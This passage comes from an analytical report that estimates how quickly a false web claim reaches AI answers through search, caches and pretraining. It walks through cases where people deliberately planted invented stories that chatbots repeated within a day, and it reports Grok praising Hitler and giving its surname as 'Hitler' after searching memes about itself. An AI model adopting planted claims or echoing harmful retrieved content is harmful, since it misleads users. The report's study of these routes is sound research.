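For the fluent articles, it combined a random selection of the real results and worked in distinctive keywords from them, as a content farm might. For the altered articles, it wrote a clickbait draft without seeing the real results, then replaced names and numbers with plausible but wrong ones. When the added documents made up half of the pool, the results were:

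| Added documents | Ranker | Share of top ten | Share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent articles | BM25 | 68% | 77% | 69% |
| Fluent articles | Language model | 76% | 79% | 71% |
| Altered articles | BM25 | 24% | 0.1% | 67% |
| Altered articles | Language model | 0.01% | 0% | 69% |

Without added documents, 68% of answers were correct with either ranker. The fluent articles replaced most of the top ten without making the answers worse, so someone monitoring only accuracy would not have noticed the change.

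The language model kept the altered articles out almost completely, but this is weak evidence that it would keep out an unintentional error. The altered articles began as clickbait and drew on none of the real results, so the ranker may have rejected them for their style or lack of substance. The how-to page has neither problem. A ranker could reject it for its wrong number only if it had access to the right number or compared the page with others.

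The fluent articles were not all reliable either. A more capable model checked every document against a reference answer, and 67% of the fluent articles passed, as did 52% of the real search results and 38% of the altered articles. Some of the fluent articles that failed may have left the question unanswered, which would also explain the low score of the real results. Yu and colleagues did not report separately how high the failing articles ranked.

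It seems reasonable to give a page with an honest error the same k as a correct page of similar quality, but a lower chance of adoption, a. For example, an instance that opens three pages and finds a limit of 100 on two of them has a reason to doubt the third if it gives a different limit.

The experiment also suggests how much a ranker's preference for fluent model-written text could shorten the wait. The articles made up 76% of the top ten, about 1.5 times their share of the pool. If k rises by the same factor, the mean wait falls by a third, for example from 33 days to 22. This may overstate the effect for an ordinary blog page, because the articles in the experiment contained keywords chosen to help them rank. The number of competing pages can change the wait far more than this preference does.

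### Questions that few pages answer

When almost no pages answer a question, a new page can reach the top of the results because the search engine has nothing better to return. Researchers call such a gap a data void. The default limit of a little-used PostgreSQL add-on might be one, and a wrong how-to page about the add-on could be the only result. PostgreSQL's own connection limit is not a data void, since it appears in the manual and on many other pages.

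The test by Guerra and colleagues gives an idea of how often an instance uses a page in this position. Each of their 56 pages was about a different invented topic, and their questions used words that matched the topic. Pages on an established site appeared in 38% to 78% of answers, depending on the model. Pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google appeared in 14% to 43%, and pages on sites that they left for crawlers to find never appeared.

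The established site helped a lot with Gemini (78% against 14%) but not with ChatGPT (38% against 43%). Each figure comes from only about 20 pages, so small differences mean little. Pages tied to a recent event did best overall, perhaps because search engines favor recent material.

These percentages combine searching, reading and adopting, so they can replace the whole product s × k × a. They may be slightly high, because a few answers only listed the page as a source without using its content. Google indexed the established and submitted sites within 48 hours, but AI companies' crawlers took ten days to reach the established site. The researchers then waited until each model gave mostly the same results from day to day and took their final measurements on day 25, so the rates in the first few days could have been lower.

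With ten relevant sessions a day, a product of 0.38 to 0.78 gives a mean wait of three to six hours. But questions that few pages answer are often rarely asked. With one relevant session a week, the same product gives a mean wait of 9 to 18 days, most of which is time spent waiting for someone to ask the question.

Data voids also seem to be uncommon in ordinary searches. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found relatively few among the queries it tested, though it describes its figure as a likely lower bound for web search in general. A small k is therefore the better starting assumption for most errors. A large k is appropriate when a test search returns little besides the faulty page, and the estimate then depends mostly on n.

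## Allowing for caches

A model instance may read a cached copy of a page instead of the current version. Depending on the tool, a cache can delay an error by minutes or weeks, or not at all. The delay also depends on whether the error is on a new page or in a change to an old one, and on what the tool does when it has no copy.

### Where the copies are

Many sites use a content delivery network, which keeps copies of their pages on servers close to readers. The site's owner usually decides how long the network may keep each copy, from a few seconds to months. Crawlers and fetch tools often receive these copies, so a live fetch can return a page that is an hour old. The network has no old copy of a brand-new page, but a crawler may not find that page if the network's copy of a blog's front page was made before the link was added.

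The search provider stores the text that its crawler downloaded on the last visit. Snippets usually come from this store, so a snippet can show an old figure after the page has changed, until the crawler returns. A tool that reads only from the store can't open a new page until the crawler has visited it.

A fetch tool, which opens a page at a known address, often has its own cache. If another session has just opened the how-to page, the tool can return the same text without contacting the blog. The fetch tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, caches each page for 15 minutes, according to documentation from Mintlify.

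The developer of an application such as a help-desk chatbot can also save whole answers and return them when other users ask the same question. This delays the effect of new pages as well as changes to existing ones, because no instance searches the web for that question until the saved answer expires. If the chatbot answered on Monday that the connection limit is 100, and it keeps answers for a week, the faulty how-to page can't affect the answer to that question before the following Monday. Prompt caching doesn't cause this delay, because it saves only the model's processing of text it has already read, and the model still writes a new answer.

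### How long a cache delays an error

Let τ be the lifetime of a cached copy, the time for which the cache returns it before downloading the page again. If the cache downloads any page that it lacks, the delays are:

new page, no copy in the cache: 0

change to a page already in the cache: up to τ, and τ/2 on average

The average is τ/2 for the same reason that the mean wait for evenly spaced crawler visits is I/2. If the tool reads only from a store and never downloads a missing page, a new page waits until the store adds it. That wait depends on the crawl interval, not on τ.

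Suppose the company blog posts the how-to page at noon on Monday, and a user pastes its address into a chat at 12:05. Nobody has opened the page before, so the fetch tool has no copy and downloads the page from the blog. The figure of 500 enters the instance's context at 12:05, and would do so even if the tool kept copies for a year.

Suppose the blog has a correct how-to page, and at noon on Monday someone replaces it with a model's rewrite that changes 100 to 500. The fetch tool keeps copies for 24 hours and last downloaded the page at 8 p.m. on Sunday. Instances that open the page will read the correct figure until 8 p.m. on Monday, eight hours after the change. Over many such edits, the delay would average 12 hours. A cache can also prolong an error in the same way after someone corrects the page.

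In the third case, the page is new again, but the tool reads only from a store that adds the blog's new pages once a week. The wait averages three and a half days and can last seven. Pasting the address into a chat doesn't shorten the wait.

The average of τ/2 assumes that the cache has a copy whenever the page changes. This is nearly true for a popular page, because somebody requests it again soon after each copy expires. For a page with few readers, the cache is often empty. If requests for the page arrive at random, f times a day on average, and τ is in days:

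chance that the cache holds a copy = (f × τ) / (1 + f × τ)

The mean delay is the chance that the page is in the cache multiplied by τ/2, where τ is the cache lifetime. With a lifetime of 24 hours, a page that gets 100 requests a day is in the cache 99% of the time, and the mean delay is about 12 hours. A page that gets one request every two days is there a third of the time, for a mean delay of four hours. With a 15-minute lifetime and one request a day, the chance is about 1%, so the cache can be ignored in an estimate.

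If a page passes through two caches, their delays add up. Suppose the fetch tool keeps copies for 24 hours and the blog's delivery network keeps them for six. The tool may download a copy that is already almost six hours old and then keep it for another day. A change to a popular page can therefore take up to 30 hours to reach an instance, and takes 15 on average.

### Which tools read live pages

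OpenAI's web search tool for developers has live access by default, according to two of the company's guides, one from late 2026 and *Web search*, a September 2026 guide to its interface for building agents. An older preview version of the tool ignores the setting that restricts it to stored pages, so a developer who uses that setting may still get live pages.

Even with live access, an instance that has to get a page's address from a search must wait for the page to be crawled and indexed. To reduce the risk of data leaks, Anthropic's fetch tool opens only addresses that have appeared in the conversation, such as in a user's message or a search result.

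Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads stored pages by default. A May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Config basics* describes the "cache" as an index of web results that OpenAI maintains. Under the rule above, this index is a store, so new pages enter it only after a delay. OpenAI chose this default partly to reduce prompt injection, in which a page contains instructions meant to take control of the agent.

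The default changes to live if the user gives Codex full access to the computer, without the sandbox that normally limits what it can do. New errors can therefore reach the agent soonest in the sessions that restrict it least. Such an agent, told to set up a database, could read a how-to page posted that morning and change the configuration minutes later.

Codex also has an indexed mode between these two, introduced on June 22, 2026. Vaughan's *Indexed Web Search* describes it as searching the live web but opening only pages that OpenAI's servers approve. OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample configuration file from September 2026, confirms that the modes are disabled, cached, indexed and live, with cached still the default. It describes indexed mode only as controlling outside access through the search index. If Vaughan's description is right, an instance in this mode might see a new page's snippet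 before it can open the page. If the snippet contained "500", that would be enough to expose the instance.

Some ChatGPT accounts for organisations, including certain business, education and government ones, also search only stored pages. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, a help page from summer 2026, says that ChatGPT can't retrieve a page missing from the index or cache, even if the user supplies the address. OpenAI doesn't guarantee how often it refreshes any page, and it lists new and rarely visited pages among those likely to be missing or out of date. An error on a little-known blog could therefore take a long time to reach these accounts through search. But OpenAI suggests pasting in the text of an unavailable page, and a user who does so brings the error into the context immediately.

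Anthropic has a cache between the model and the web. Its *Web fetch tool* (June 2026 version) notes that the fetched text may not be the latest version of the page. Anthropic manages the cache automatically and may change how it works for different kinds of content, so there is no published τ for the formula.

The cache is on by default, but developers who use newer versions of the tool can bypass it, according to Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese version of the same guide from November 2026. Because a fresh download takes longer, Anthropic recommends bypassing the cache only for sources that change quickly or when a user explicitly asks for the latest content. A database how-to page would rarely meet either condition, so most requests for it will probably go through the cache.

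The same model can also behave differently on another company's service. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs some of OpenAI's models with a search tool that uses Amazon's own index. According to AWS's *Web Search*, as of August 2026, the tool searches and opens pages from a stored snapshot of the web, even if the customer permits outside access. AWS may add live access later. A developer who moves an application from OpenAI's service to Bedrock could get only stored pages, even with the same model and live-access setting. Codex always requests stored pages when it runs through Bedrock.

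If Bedrock has no copy of a page, the model may tell the user so or answer from the best information it has. In the database example, it might give the correct limit of 100 from its weights. AWS suggests using the tool to look up specific configuration values, among other things, so checking a database's connection limit is a typical use. AWS runs a separate search system in each of three US regions and doesn't send index data between them. A new page might therefore become available in Virginia before Oregon, and an estimate for one region may be wrong for another.

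### Claude and the outdated Slack limits

A case from July 2026 shows what a stale copy can look like to a user. Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026), a post on the Japanese technology company's blog, describes an attempt to use a new kind of table in Slack, the workplace messaging service. The writer asked Claude to research the specifications, and Claude gave limits of 101 rows and 10,000 characters. The writer later continued with ChatGPT, which gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters, the same figures as Slack's official page.

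Claude's answer linked to the correct page. The writer switched Claude models and repeated the research several times, but Claude gave the old limits each time and attributed them to the official documentation. The writer concluded that a cached page was the most likely cause and found no way to bypass the cache in Claude's ordinary chat service.

This explanation is plausible. The cache is outside the model, so changing the model would not change the text that the tool returned. But the writer had no record of that text or of when the tool downloaded it. If the repeated attempts were in the same conversation, the later models could also have copied the first answer from their context. ChatGPT's correct answer also fits, but the writer cited the developer guide for the default of live access, and the ChatGPT app may work differently.

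The case gives no direct measurement of τ, because the post doesn't include the date Slack changed its page, but it suggests that τ was more than a few minutes. With a 15-minute cache, the writer could have received the old limits only by asking within 15 minutes of Slack's edit, which would be unlikely. If a cache was responsible, it probably kept its copy of the page for hours or days.

The old limits were presumably correct when Slack published them, so this was not a model error spreading, but a cache would treat one the same way. The practical harm was small, since a table with 101 rows still works when the limit is 201. If Slack had lowered the limits instead, a program built on the old figures could have failed.

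### Checking which copy an instance read

A tester first needs to know which mode the instance uses. This can depend on the product, the company that hosts the model, the version of the tool and the user's permissions, so the model's name isn't enough to identify it. If the mode is unclear, the tester can post a new, unlinked page containing a made-up word and immediately give the instance the address. If the instance can repeat the word, its tool downloads missing pages. If the request fails several times while other new pages open normally in a browser, the tool probably reads only from a store, although the site may also be blocking it.

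If a page changed, the next step is to look for a retrieval time. Anthropic's fetch tool for developers includes one, called `retrieved_at`, with each page. If that time is earlier than the edit, the instance read the old version. A later time is weaker evidence that it read the new one, because the tool may have downloaded an old copy from the site's delivery network. OpenAI warns that offline search in ChatGPT may not show when it stored a page, so the only check there may be to compare the answer with dated versions of the page.

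Without a retrieval time, one can estimate τ by editing a test page at random times and having an instance read it every few minutes until the new text appears. The frequent reading keeps a copy in the cache, so each wait should fall between zero and τ. The average wait is about half of τ, and after nine edits the longest wait will be about 90% of τ on average. The test page should be of the same kind as the pages being studied, since a provider may cache some kinds longer than others.

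It also matters whether many users share the cache. If 1,000 sessions read the how-to page through one cache, none of them gets an edit until the cached copy expires, and then all of them can get it at once. The affected share can stay at zero for hours and then jump within minutes. Agreement between instances is weak evidence here, because ten instances that give the same figure may all have read the same stale copy. The blog's server log may also undercount readings, showing one download for all 1,000.

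## Checking the retrieval estimate against documented cases

In a few published cases, somebody recorded both when a claim appeared online and when a model repeated it. The delay between the two covers the whole retrieval route, so it can be compared with the stage-by-stage estimate. Most of the delays are about a day, which is shorter than the estimate for an ordinary company blog. But in several cases the person who published the claim also asked a model about it straight away, so there was no wait for a relevant question.

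### Grok's surname

The closest case to a loop within one model family involves Grok, a chatbot from xAI, which also owns the social network X. Grok replies to users in public posts on X, so any mistakes in those replies are immediately public.

| Date in July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Weekend of July 4 | xAI changes Grok's instructions |
| July 8 | Grok praises Hitler in posts on X and calls itself "MechaHitler" |
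| July 9 | xAI releases a new model, Grok 4 |
| July 13 | Users report that Grok 4 gives its surname as "Hitler" |
| July 15 | xAI blames web search results and changes the instructions again |

The first error probably did not come from a search. Czopek reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) that the new instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which the Grok account blamed several lines of the instructions, including one that led Grok to echo views already posted in the same thread. By the evening of July 8, the account had announced that xAI was removing the posts.

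The Intercept also dates the release of Grok 4 to the day after the outburst. On July 13, a user named Riley Goodside posted a recording in which Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, gave its surname as "Hitler" in five separate chats. Other users got the same answer, but some got "Smith", "4" or "none", according to TechIssuesToday. According to xAI, as quoted by Willison (2025), the model has no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler".

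The delay was therefore at most five days from the first posts and four days from the release of Grok 4. The search tool could have returned the meme much sooner, because nobody would have seen it until someone asked the chatbot for its surname, and the first person to ask may not have posted the answer.

Training is a poor explanation because the model's data was too old. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)* gives a knowledge cutoff of November 2024, and Microsoft's *Grok 4* dates the training data to December 2024. The meme appeared more than six months after both dates. A late round of fine-tuning could in principle have added it, but xAI would have had to collect the posts, train on them and release the result within days.

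One user also posted direct evidence of a search, a screenshot of the reasoning Grok displayed before answering. The reasoning referred to recent X posts showing Grok 4 Heavy giving "Hitler" as its surname. A model's displayed reasoning can be inaccurate, but this text described posts made after the training data ended. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar logs from a few days earlier, in which Grok 4 searched X for Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects.

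Some doubt remains. Willison (2025) noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the model would not show users its instructions, so outsiders could not rule out that a line in them contributed. TechIssuesToday also found screenshots of an older Grok and of other companies' models giving the same surname, though those models may have searched too.

Much of the text Grok retrieved came from people discussing its output. They joked about "MechaHitler", and then posted screenshots of Grok giving its surname as Hitler. Presumably few of them believed the chatbot was called that, but even posts mocking the answer put "Grok" and "Hitler" together in the search results. Deleting Grok's original posts could not remove this discussion.

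The error seems to have gone through two cycles. The first took up to five days and changed the claim from a nickname to a surname. The second, from the first posts about the surname to an answer based on such posts, apparently took about a day. Few other errors are likely to spread this quickly. Grok could search X directly, so no outside crawler had to find the posts first, and many people were asking the same odd question and publishing the replies. The wrong connection limit on the how-to page would not spread further until somebody wrote and posted another page.

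xAI's fix was a new instruction. It told Grok not to trust outside sources on X or the web about its own identity and to avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked". The change came two days after the reports of July 13 and needed no retraining, which also fits retrieval. Such a rule works only for questions that a model can answer without looking anything up. It would not suit database settings, where a search is often the best way to get the right number.

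### Two invented stories

In early 2026, two people deliberately measured how quickly errors spread through retrieval. One was Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, who published a page on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". The page ranked him first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said that the site gets little traffic and that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Gemini copied the page almost word for word, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Claude did not repeat the claim, either because it was less prone to accept such claims or because it had not yet found the page.

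The search consultant Lily Ray had given Germain the idea. Ray describes a similar test in *The AI Slop Loop*. In January 2026, she posted an AI-written article on her blog about an update to Google's ranking system that had never happened, and added that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews presented the update as real, although her blog was the only source. When asked about the pizza, they linked it to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but with a warning that it did not match Google's official announcements.

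Ray's case is closer to a real model error, because a model wrote the article. Many other sites linked to hers, which probably helped, but Germain got the same result without much traffic.

Both results are faster than the estimate of one and a half to two days for the company blog. If the wait for the crawler to visit the front page and the wait for it to follow the new link are random and average a day each, and indexing takes an hour, a page has about a 25% chance of entering the index within 24 hours. The chance that two such pages both do is about 6%. If each wait averages six hours instead, the chance for one page rises to 90%. So Google's crawler probably visited both sites several times a day, unless the writers submitted the pages by hand, as Solís did when testing llms.txt generators. With monthly visits, which the earlier example assumed for a new personal site, Germain's page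 would have had about a 1% chance of entering the index within 24 hours.

The retrieval route was slower for some systems in an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who published 27 articles and questioned ten AI search platforms every day for 15 days. Some of the articles described concepts the researchers had made up. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, cited these on the first day after publication, while ChatGPT's citations built up on days three to five. The articles were the same, so the difference must come from the platforms, and an estimate based on the fastest assistant can be several days too short for another.

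### Lindsey Vonn's crash

News can reach AI platforms sooner than a single blog post, because many busy sites publish it at once. The skier Lindsey Vonn ruptured a knee ligament in a crash in Switzerland on January 30, 2026, a week before the Winter Olympics. Seer Interactive's *How Fast Does AI Learn?* measured how soon seven AI platforms reflected the injury. Seer is a marketing firm, and its report advises companies on which platforms to monitor.

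Seer asked the platforms the same 11 questions from January 25 to February 6 and collected 361 answers. It scored each answer from 0 (no sign of the crash) to 3 (an accurate description). All 78 answers from before the crash scored 0, so Seer did not mistake Vonn's earlier injuries for this one.

| Platform | Average score after the crash | Answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Mode | 2.80 | 59 |
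| ChatGPT | 2.64 | 19 |
| Gemini | 2.51 | 63 |
| Perplexity | 2.37 | 61 |
| Google AI Overviews | 2.26 | 39 |
| Claude | 0.08 | 60 |
| Meta AI | 0.04 | 60 |

Seer concluded that five platforms picked up the news within 24 hours. The evidence is good for four of them. Perplexity, Gemini and the two Google search products averaged between 1.2 and 2.0 on the day of the crash and between 2.6 and 2.9 the next day. The same-day scores may be too low, because Seer recorded only dates and some answers may have come before the crash. For ChatGPT, every answer after the crash came from January 31, so the data shows it had the news by then but doesn't cover the following week. Seer's advice also mentions a press release reaching Perplexity in four hours, but it didn't measure anything that precisely.

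The conclusion about the other two platforms, Claude and Meta AI, is weaker. Seer reports that neither ever picked up the news, and it expects such platforms to stay out of date until their makers retrain the models. It also says Meta AI scored 0 on every answer after the crash, but an average of 0.04 means at least one answer scored higher. The two assistants probably scored low because they were not searching the web in Seer's setup. Claude can find recent pages when it searches. In *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, 60% of Claude's citations were to pages less than six months old, while the same share of ChatGPT's were to pages less than twelve months old.

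The wording of the question mattered even on platforms that were searching. A question about Vonn's recovery routine after knee surgery scored 0 on Perplexity and AI Overviews and 1 on Gemini, because all three answered with older material about a previous operation. The news was in the index, but the question matched older pages better. For that question, the ranking estimate's k (the share of searches that lead to the new page) was close to zero.

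Vonn's crash gives only a lower limit on the delay for a single faulty page, because the how-to page is on just one site, with one front page for crawlers to visit.

### When models find a claim and reject it

A claim can arrive quickly and still have little effect. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false stories online. NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026, they asked six chatbots with web access, including Claude and Meta AI, the 30 questions.

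The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge a story at all in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%, according to the figures in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Most of the remaining answers were muddled. For instance, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

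The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories they appeared for. Google objected that many of the answers marked as failures contained useful context and that the questions were too rare to represent normal use. The second objection matters less here because a faulty page has the least competition on rare questions.

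The test did not measure speed. Some stories had been online for seven months by July, and NewsGuard had already published or prepared a rebuttal of every story, whereas a new error usually has none yet. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had covered but only 76% of those that none had. If we treat the 7% and 24% that the models did not reject as rough adoption rates, the first-adoption formula gives a wait about 3.4 times as long for a story with a fact-check. Fact-checkers are unlikely to cover a database's connection limit, but the official manual would have the same effect if the instance opened it.

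Some models also search in ways that exclude weak sources. Ray watched a paid ChatGPT model, GPT-5.4, answer a question about a real Google update in March 2026. It added the names of two trusted specialists to its searches and restricted some of those searches to the specialists' own pages. A page on an unknown blog cannot appear in a search restricted this way, however soon it enters the index. The free model at the time did less to exclude weak sources.

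### Why the published delays are probably too short

Germain and Ray chose subjects on which no other page could contradict them. Google told the BBC that these data voids were to blame for the wrong answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, 2025) similarly concludes that a lack of credible pages could explain why chatbots cited websites linked to the Kremlin, even if no attempt to manipulate the models had succeeded. Credible pages already cover PostgreSQL's connection limit, so k and the chance of adoption will usually be lower for an error about it.

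Deliberate planting also removes the longest delay, the wait for a stranger to ask a relevant question. Germain wrote a page to fit a question and then asked that question. Without planting, this wait averaged 33 days in the earlier example with ten relevant sessions a day, many times longer than the wait for crawling and indexing.

People rarely write up failed attempts. One exception is an attempt by Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, who published a page putting herself first in a later hot-dog contest. The assistant she tested still named Germain. He thought this was because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim by then, even though the BBC article explained that it was false. If each attempt has a 25% chance of working within a day, ten attempts will produce two or three successes on average, and readers may hear only about those.

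In unplanned cases, the bias can also go in the opposite direction, because people notice an error some time after it first spreads. Ray came across one such error in 2025, when Perplexity described a Google update that did not exist, the "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update". Perplexity cited posts on two marketing agencies' blogs, which Ray judged to be AI-written, and other sites had repeated the story. This case is consistent with an accidental loop, but we can't calculate the delay without knowing when the posts were published and when the first wrong answer appeared.

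The fast cases therefore support cutting the crawling and indexing part of the estimate to less than a day for sites that Google visits often. They don't justify shortening the estimated wait for a relevant question or assuming that a model instance will treat what it retrieves as true.

### A harmless test

Anyone with a website can time the route without misleading people about anything important. The test needs a fact that nobody will act on, which rules out health, money, real people and software settings, including the wrong connection limit.

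Suppose the company with the blog names its office fern Quorvelin and posts a short page about it. Before the page goes up, a search for the word should return nothing. If the fern really has that name, the page is true, and a crawler will treat it the same way as a false one. But no other page contradicts it, so the test measures whether and when the claim arrives rather than the chance that a model adopts an error.

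The tester should ask three questions before publication and again in every round afterwards:

- What is the company's office fern called? This is the test question, and it must not contain the made-up word.
- What is the company's office kettle called? The kettle also has a made-up name, but the company never publishes it. A correct answer would mean that the name had leaked, and a wrong one that the instance is willing to guess.
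- In what year did the company start? An old page on the site gives the answer. If the instance can't find it, the tool may not be searching, or the site may be blocking it.

Naming the company in a question makes the page easy to find. A fourth question, such as "Which companies have named their office ferns?", would show how the page ranks for users who have never heard of the company.

The rounds could be hourly for two days and daily for the next two months. Each question needs a new chat with memory turned off, or an instance may repeat something from an earlier session. Each round needs several attempts at each question because answers vary. If an instance uses the page 40% of the time, a single attempt has a 60% chance of missing it, but five attempts have only an 8% chance of all missing it. Guerra and colleagues found that frequent questions made ChatGPT temporarily limit their free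 accounts, so the schedule should allow for gaps.

For each answer, the tester should save the time, the product, the model, the search mode and the list of sources. It helps to separate answers that give the fern's name from those that only list the page as a source. The arrival time lies between the last round without the name and the first round with it.

The server log helps split the total into stages. Suppose Google's crawler downloaded the page nine hours after publication, the page first appeared in a Google search at hour 11, and an assistant that uses Google's index first gave the name at hour 14. Crawling then took nine hours, indexing took up to two, and the assistant took about three more. If a visitor identified as ChatGPT-User opens the page seconds after a question, the instance probably read it by live fetch, so the time shouldn't count as a measurement of the index. Visitors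 can fake these names, so it is worth comparing their network addresses with the lists the companies publish.

The tester should post ten pages, each with its own made-up word and at a random time, to get a rough distribution of delays, because the delay for a single page could be unusually short or long. The tester should decide in advance to report all ten, including any that never appear. If none appears, the true share of such pages that reach an instance could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

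Nobody should discuss the test online while it is running, because the discussion can affect the results. Posts about Grok's surname became search results for the same question, and by the time Gizmodo tried Germain's hot-dog question, Google and ChatGPT had changed their answers. After the test, the tester should delete the pages, set the server to report them as permanently gone, and search for the made-up words to find copies on other sites. Ray deleted her article after hearing from people who had found the story through news feeds and sites that copy other sites' posts.

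## Estimating the delay through pretraining

A search engine can index the how-to page within days, but a model can't learn from the page until a company has collected it, trained on it and released the result. For recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, this takes roughly four to six months on average. That average covers only the errors that a model learns, and a model will often learn nothing from a single page.

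### From the blog to the finished model

EU law requires makers of large models to publish a summary of their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists pages from the company's crawler, ClaudeBot, and from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Other sources include licensed datasets, printed works, text written by models, and chats from users who allow it. The crawled sites include technical documentation and open-source software, so a how-to page about a database is the kind of text Anthropic collects.

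The company then filters the text. OpenAI's account of training GPT-5.6 describes filtering for quality, reducing personal information and screening out harmful content. None of these steps would check a database's default settings, so a clearly written page with one wrong number has a good chance of passing. A filter may also drop the page for an unrelated reason. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) explains that C4, a public dataset made from a 2019 web crawl, left out pages containing code. A how-to page with a sample configuration file might have been excluded as a result.

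After filtering, the company removes duplicates, using much the same methods as a search engine, and trains the model on the rest. Opus 5's training data had more than ten trillion tokens of text. An 800-word page is about 1,000 tokens, which is less than one ten-billionth of the total.

Further tuning and testing follow. The tests are unlikely to include a question about one database's connection limit, so they would probably miss the error. The release can also come in stages. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, initially only for a limited set of organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives September 8 as the launch date on Amazon Bedrock.

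### Cutoffs and release dates

Makers usually state a training cutoff in a model's documentation, as in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. For GPT-5, *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports the cutoff, and Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) gives the release date. If a maker gives only the cutoff month, the release lag in this table runs from the last day of that month, so the true lag could be up to a month longer.

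| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Release lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | September 2021 | March 2023 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | August 7, 2025 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | November 2025 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | August 31, 2025 | December 2025 | 3 to 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2.1 |
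| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 4.3 |

The lag has shrunk so much since GPT-4 that an estimate based on 2023 models would be more than a year too long today. But most of the drop had happened by the end of 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's lag was slightly longer than GPT-5.2's, so the lag may not keep falling.

### The average time to release

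Suppose a company sets a new cutoff every G days and the release lag is L. As with evenly spaced crawler visits, the mean wait for the next cutoff is half the interval, so:

mean time to release = G/2 + L

The wait ranges from L for a page posted just before a cutoff to G + L for a page posted just after one. The company also has to collect the page before the cutoff, so if collection takes c days on average, the mean wait rises to c + G/2 + L.

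G is the time between successive different cutoffs, which can be longer than the time between releases. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Opus 4.6 has data up to August 2025 and Opus 4.7 up to January 2026. The cutoffs for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are May and June 2026, so the gaps are five, four and one months. They average 3.3 months, which makes G/2 1.7 months. The formula used earlier for uneven crawler visits is more accurate because the gaps are uneven, and it gives a mean wait of 2.1 months. Adding a release lag of about two months, as for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, gives a total of about four months.

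OpenAI's recent cutoffs are August 31, 2025 for GPT-5.2, December 1, 2025 for GPT-5.5 (according to Sulat, an independent directory of models) and April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. The gaps between them are three and five months, so an error that appears at a random time in this period also waits an average of 2.1 months for the next cutoff. Adding a lag of four months brings the total to about six months.

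Both estimates depend on very few gaps, so one long gap can change them a lot. GPT-5's cutoff was 11 months before GPT-5.2's. Including that gap raises OpenAI's mean wait to 4.1 months and the total to about eight months.

Suppose the company blog posted the how-to page on March 10, 2026, and both companies collected it within a few weeks. The page would have met the May cutoff for Opus 5, which came out on July 23, or 135 days after the page was posted. It would also have met the April 30 cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, which came out 177 days after the posting. If the blog had posted the page on May 2 instead, it would have missed GPT-6 Astra's cutoff by two days and could have appeared only in the training data of a later OpenAI model.

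The public cannot get the wrong figure from the new weights before release. An estimate of when the error reaches a typical session must also include the time users take to switch. If they move to the new model at a steady rate over 90 days, the average switching time is 45 days, and the total for GPT-6 Astra in the March example becomes 222 days. Some applications will take much longer because their developers keep using an older model as long as it is available.

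### New releases with old data

A new model does not always have a new cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. If the blog had posted the how-to page on July 1, 2026, Anthropic would have released two Fable models over the next five months without the page in their pretraining data. Fable 5.2's lag of 4.3 months also overstates how long Anthropic took to get June's data to users, because Anthropic had already done so with Fable 5.1 in September.

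Google released two models with the same cutoff within weeks of each other. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) both give a cutoff of March 2026, and the company's list of model cards dates them August 13 and September 2. Gemini 3.8 Flash is based on 3.7 Flash, and its card refers readers to the older model's card for the training data, so makers can improve a model without repeating its pretraining.

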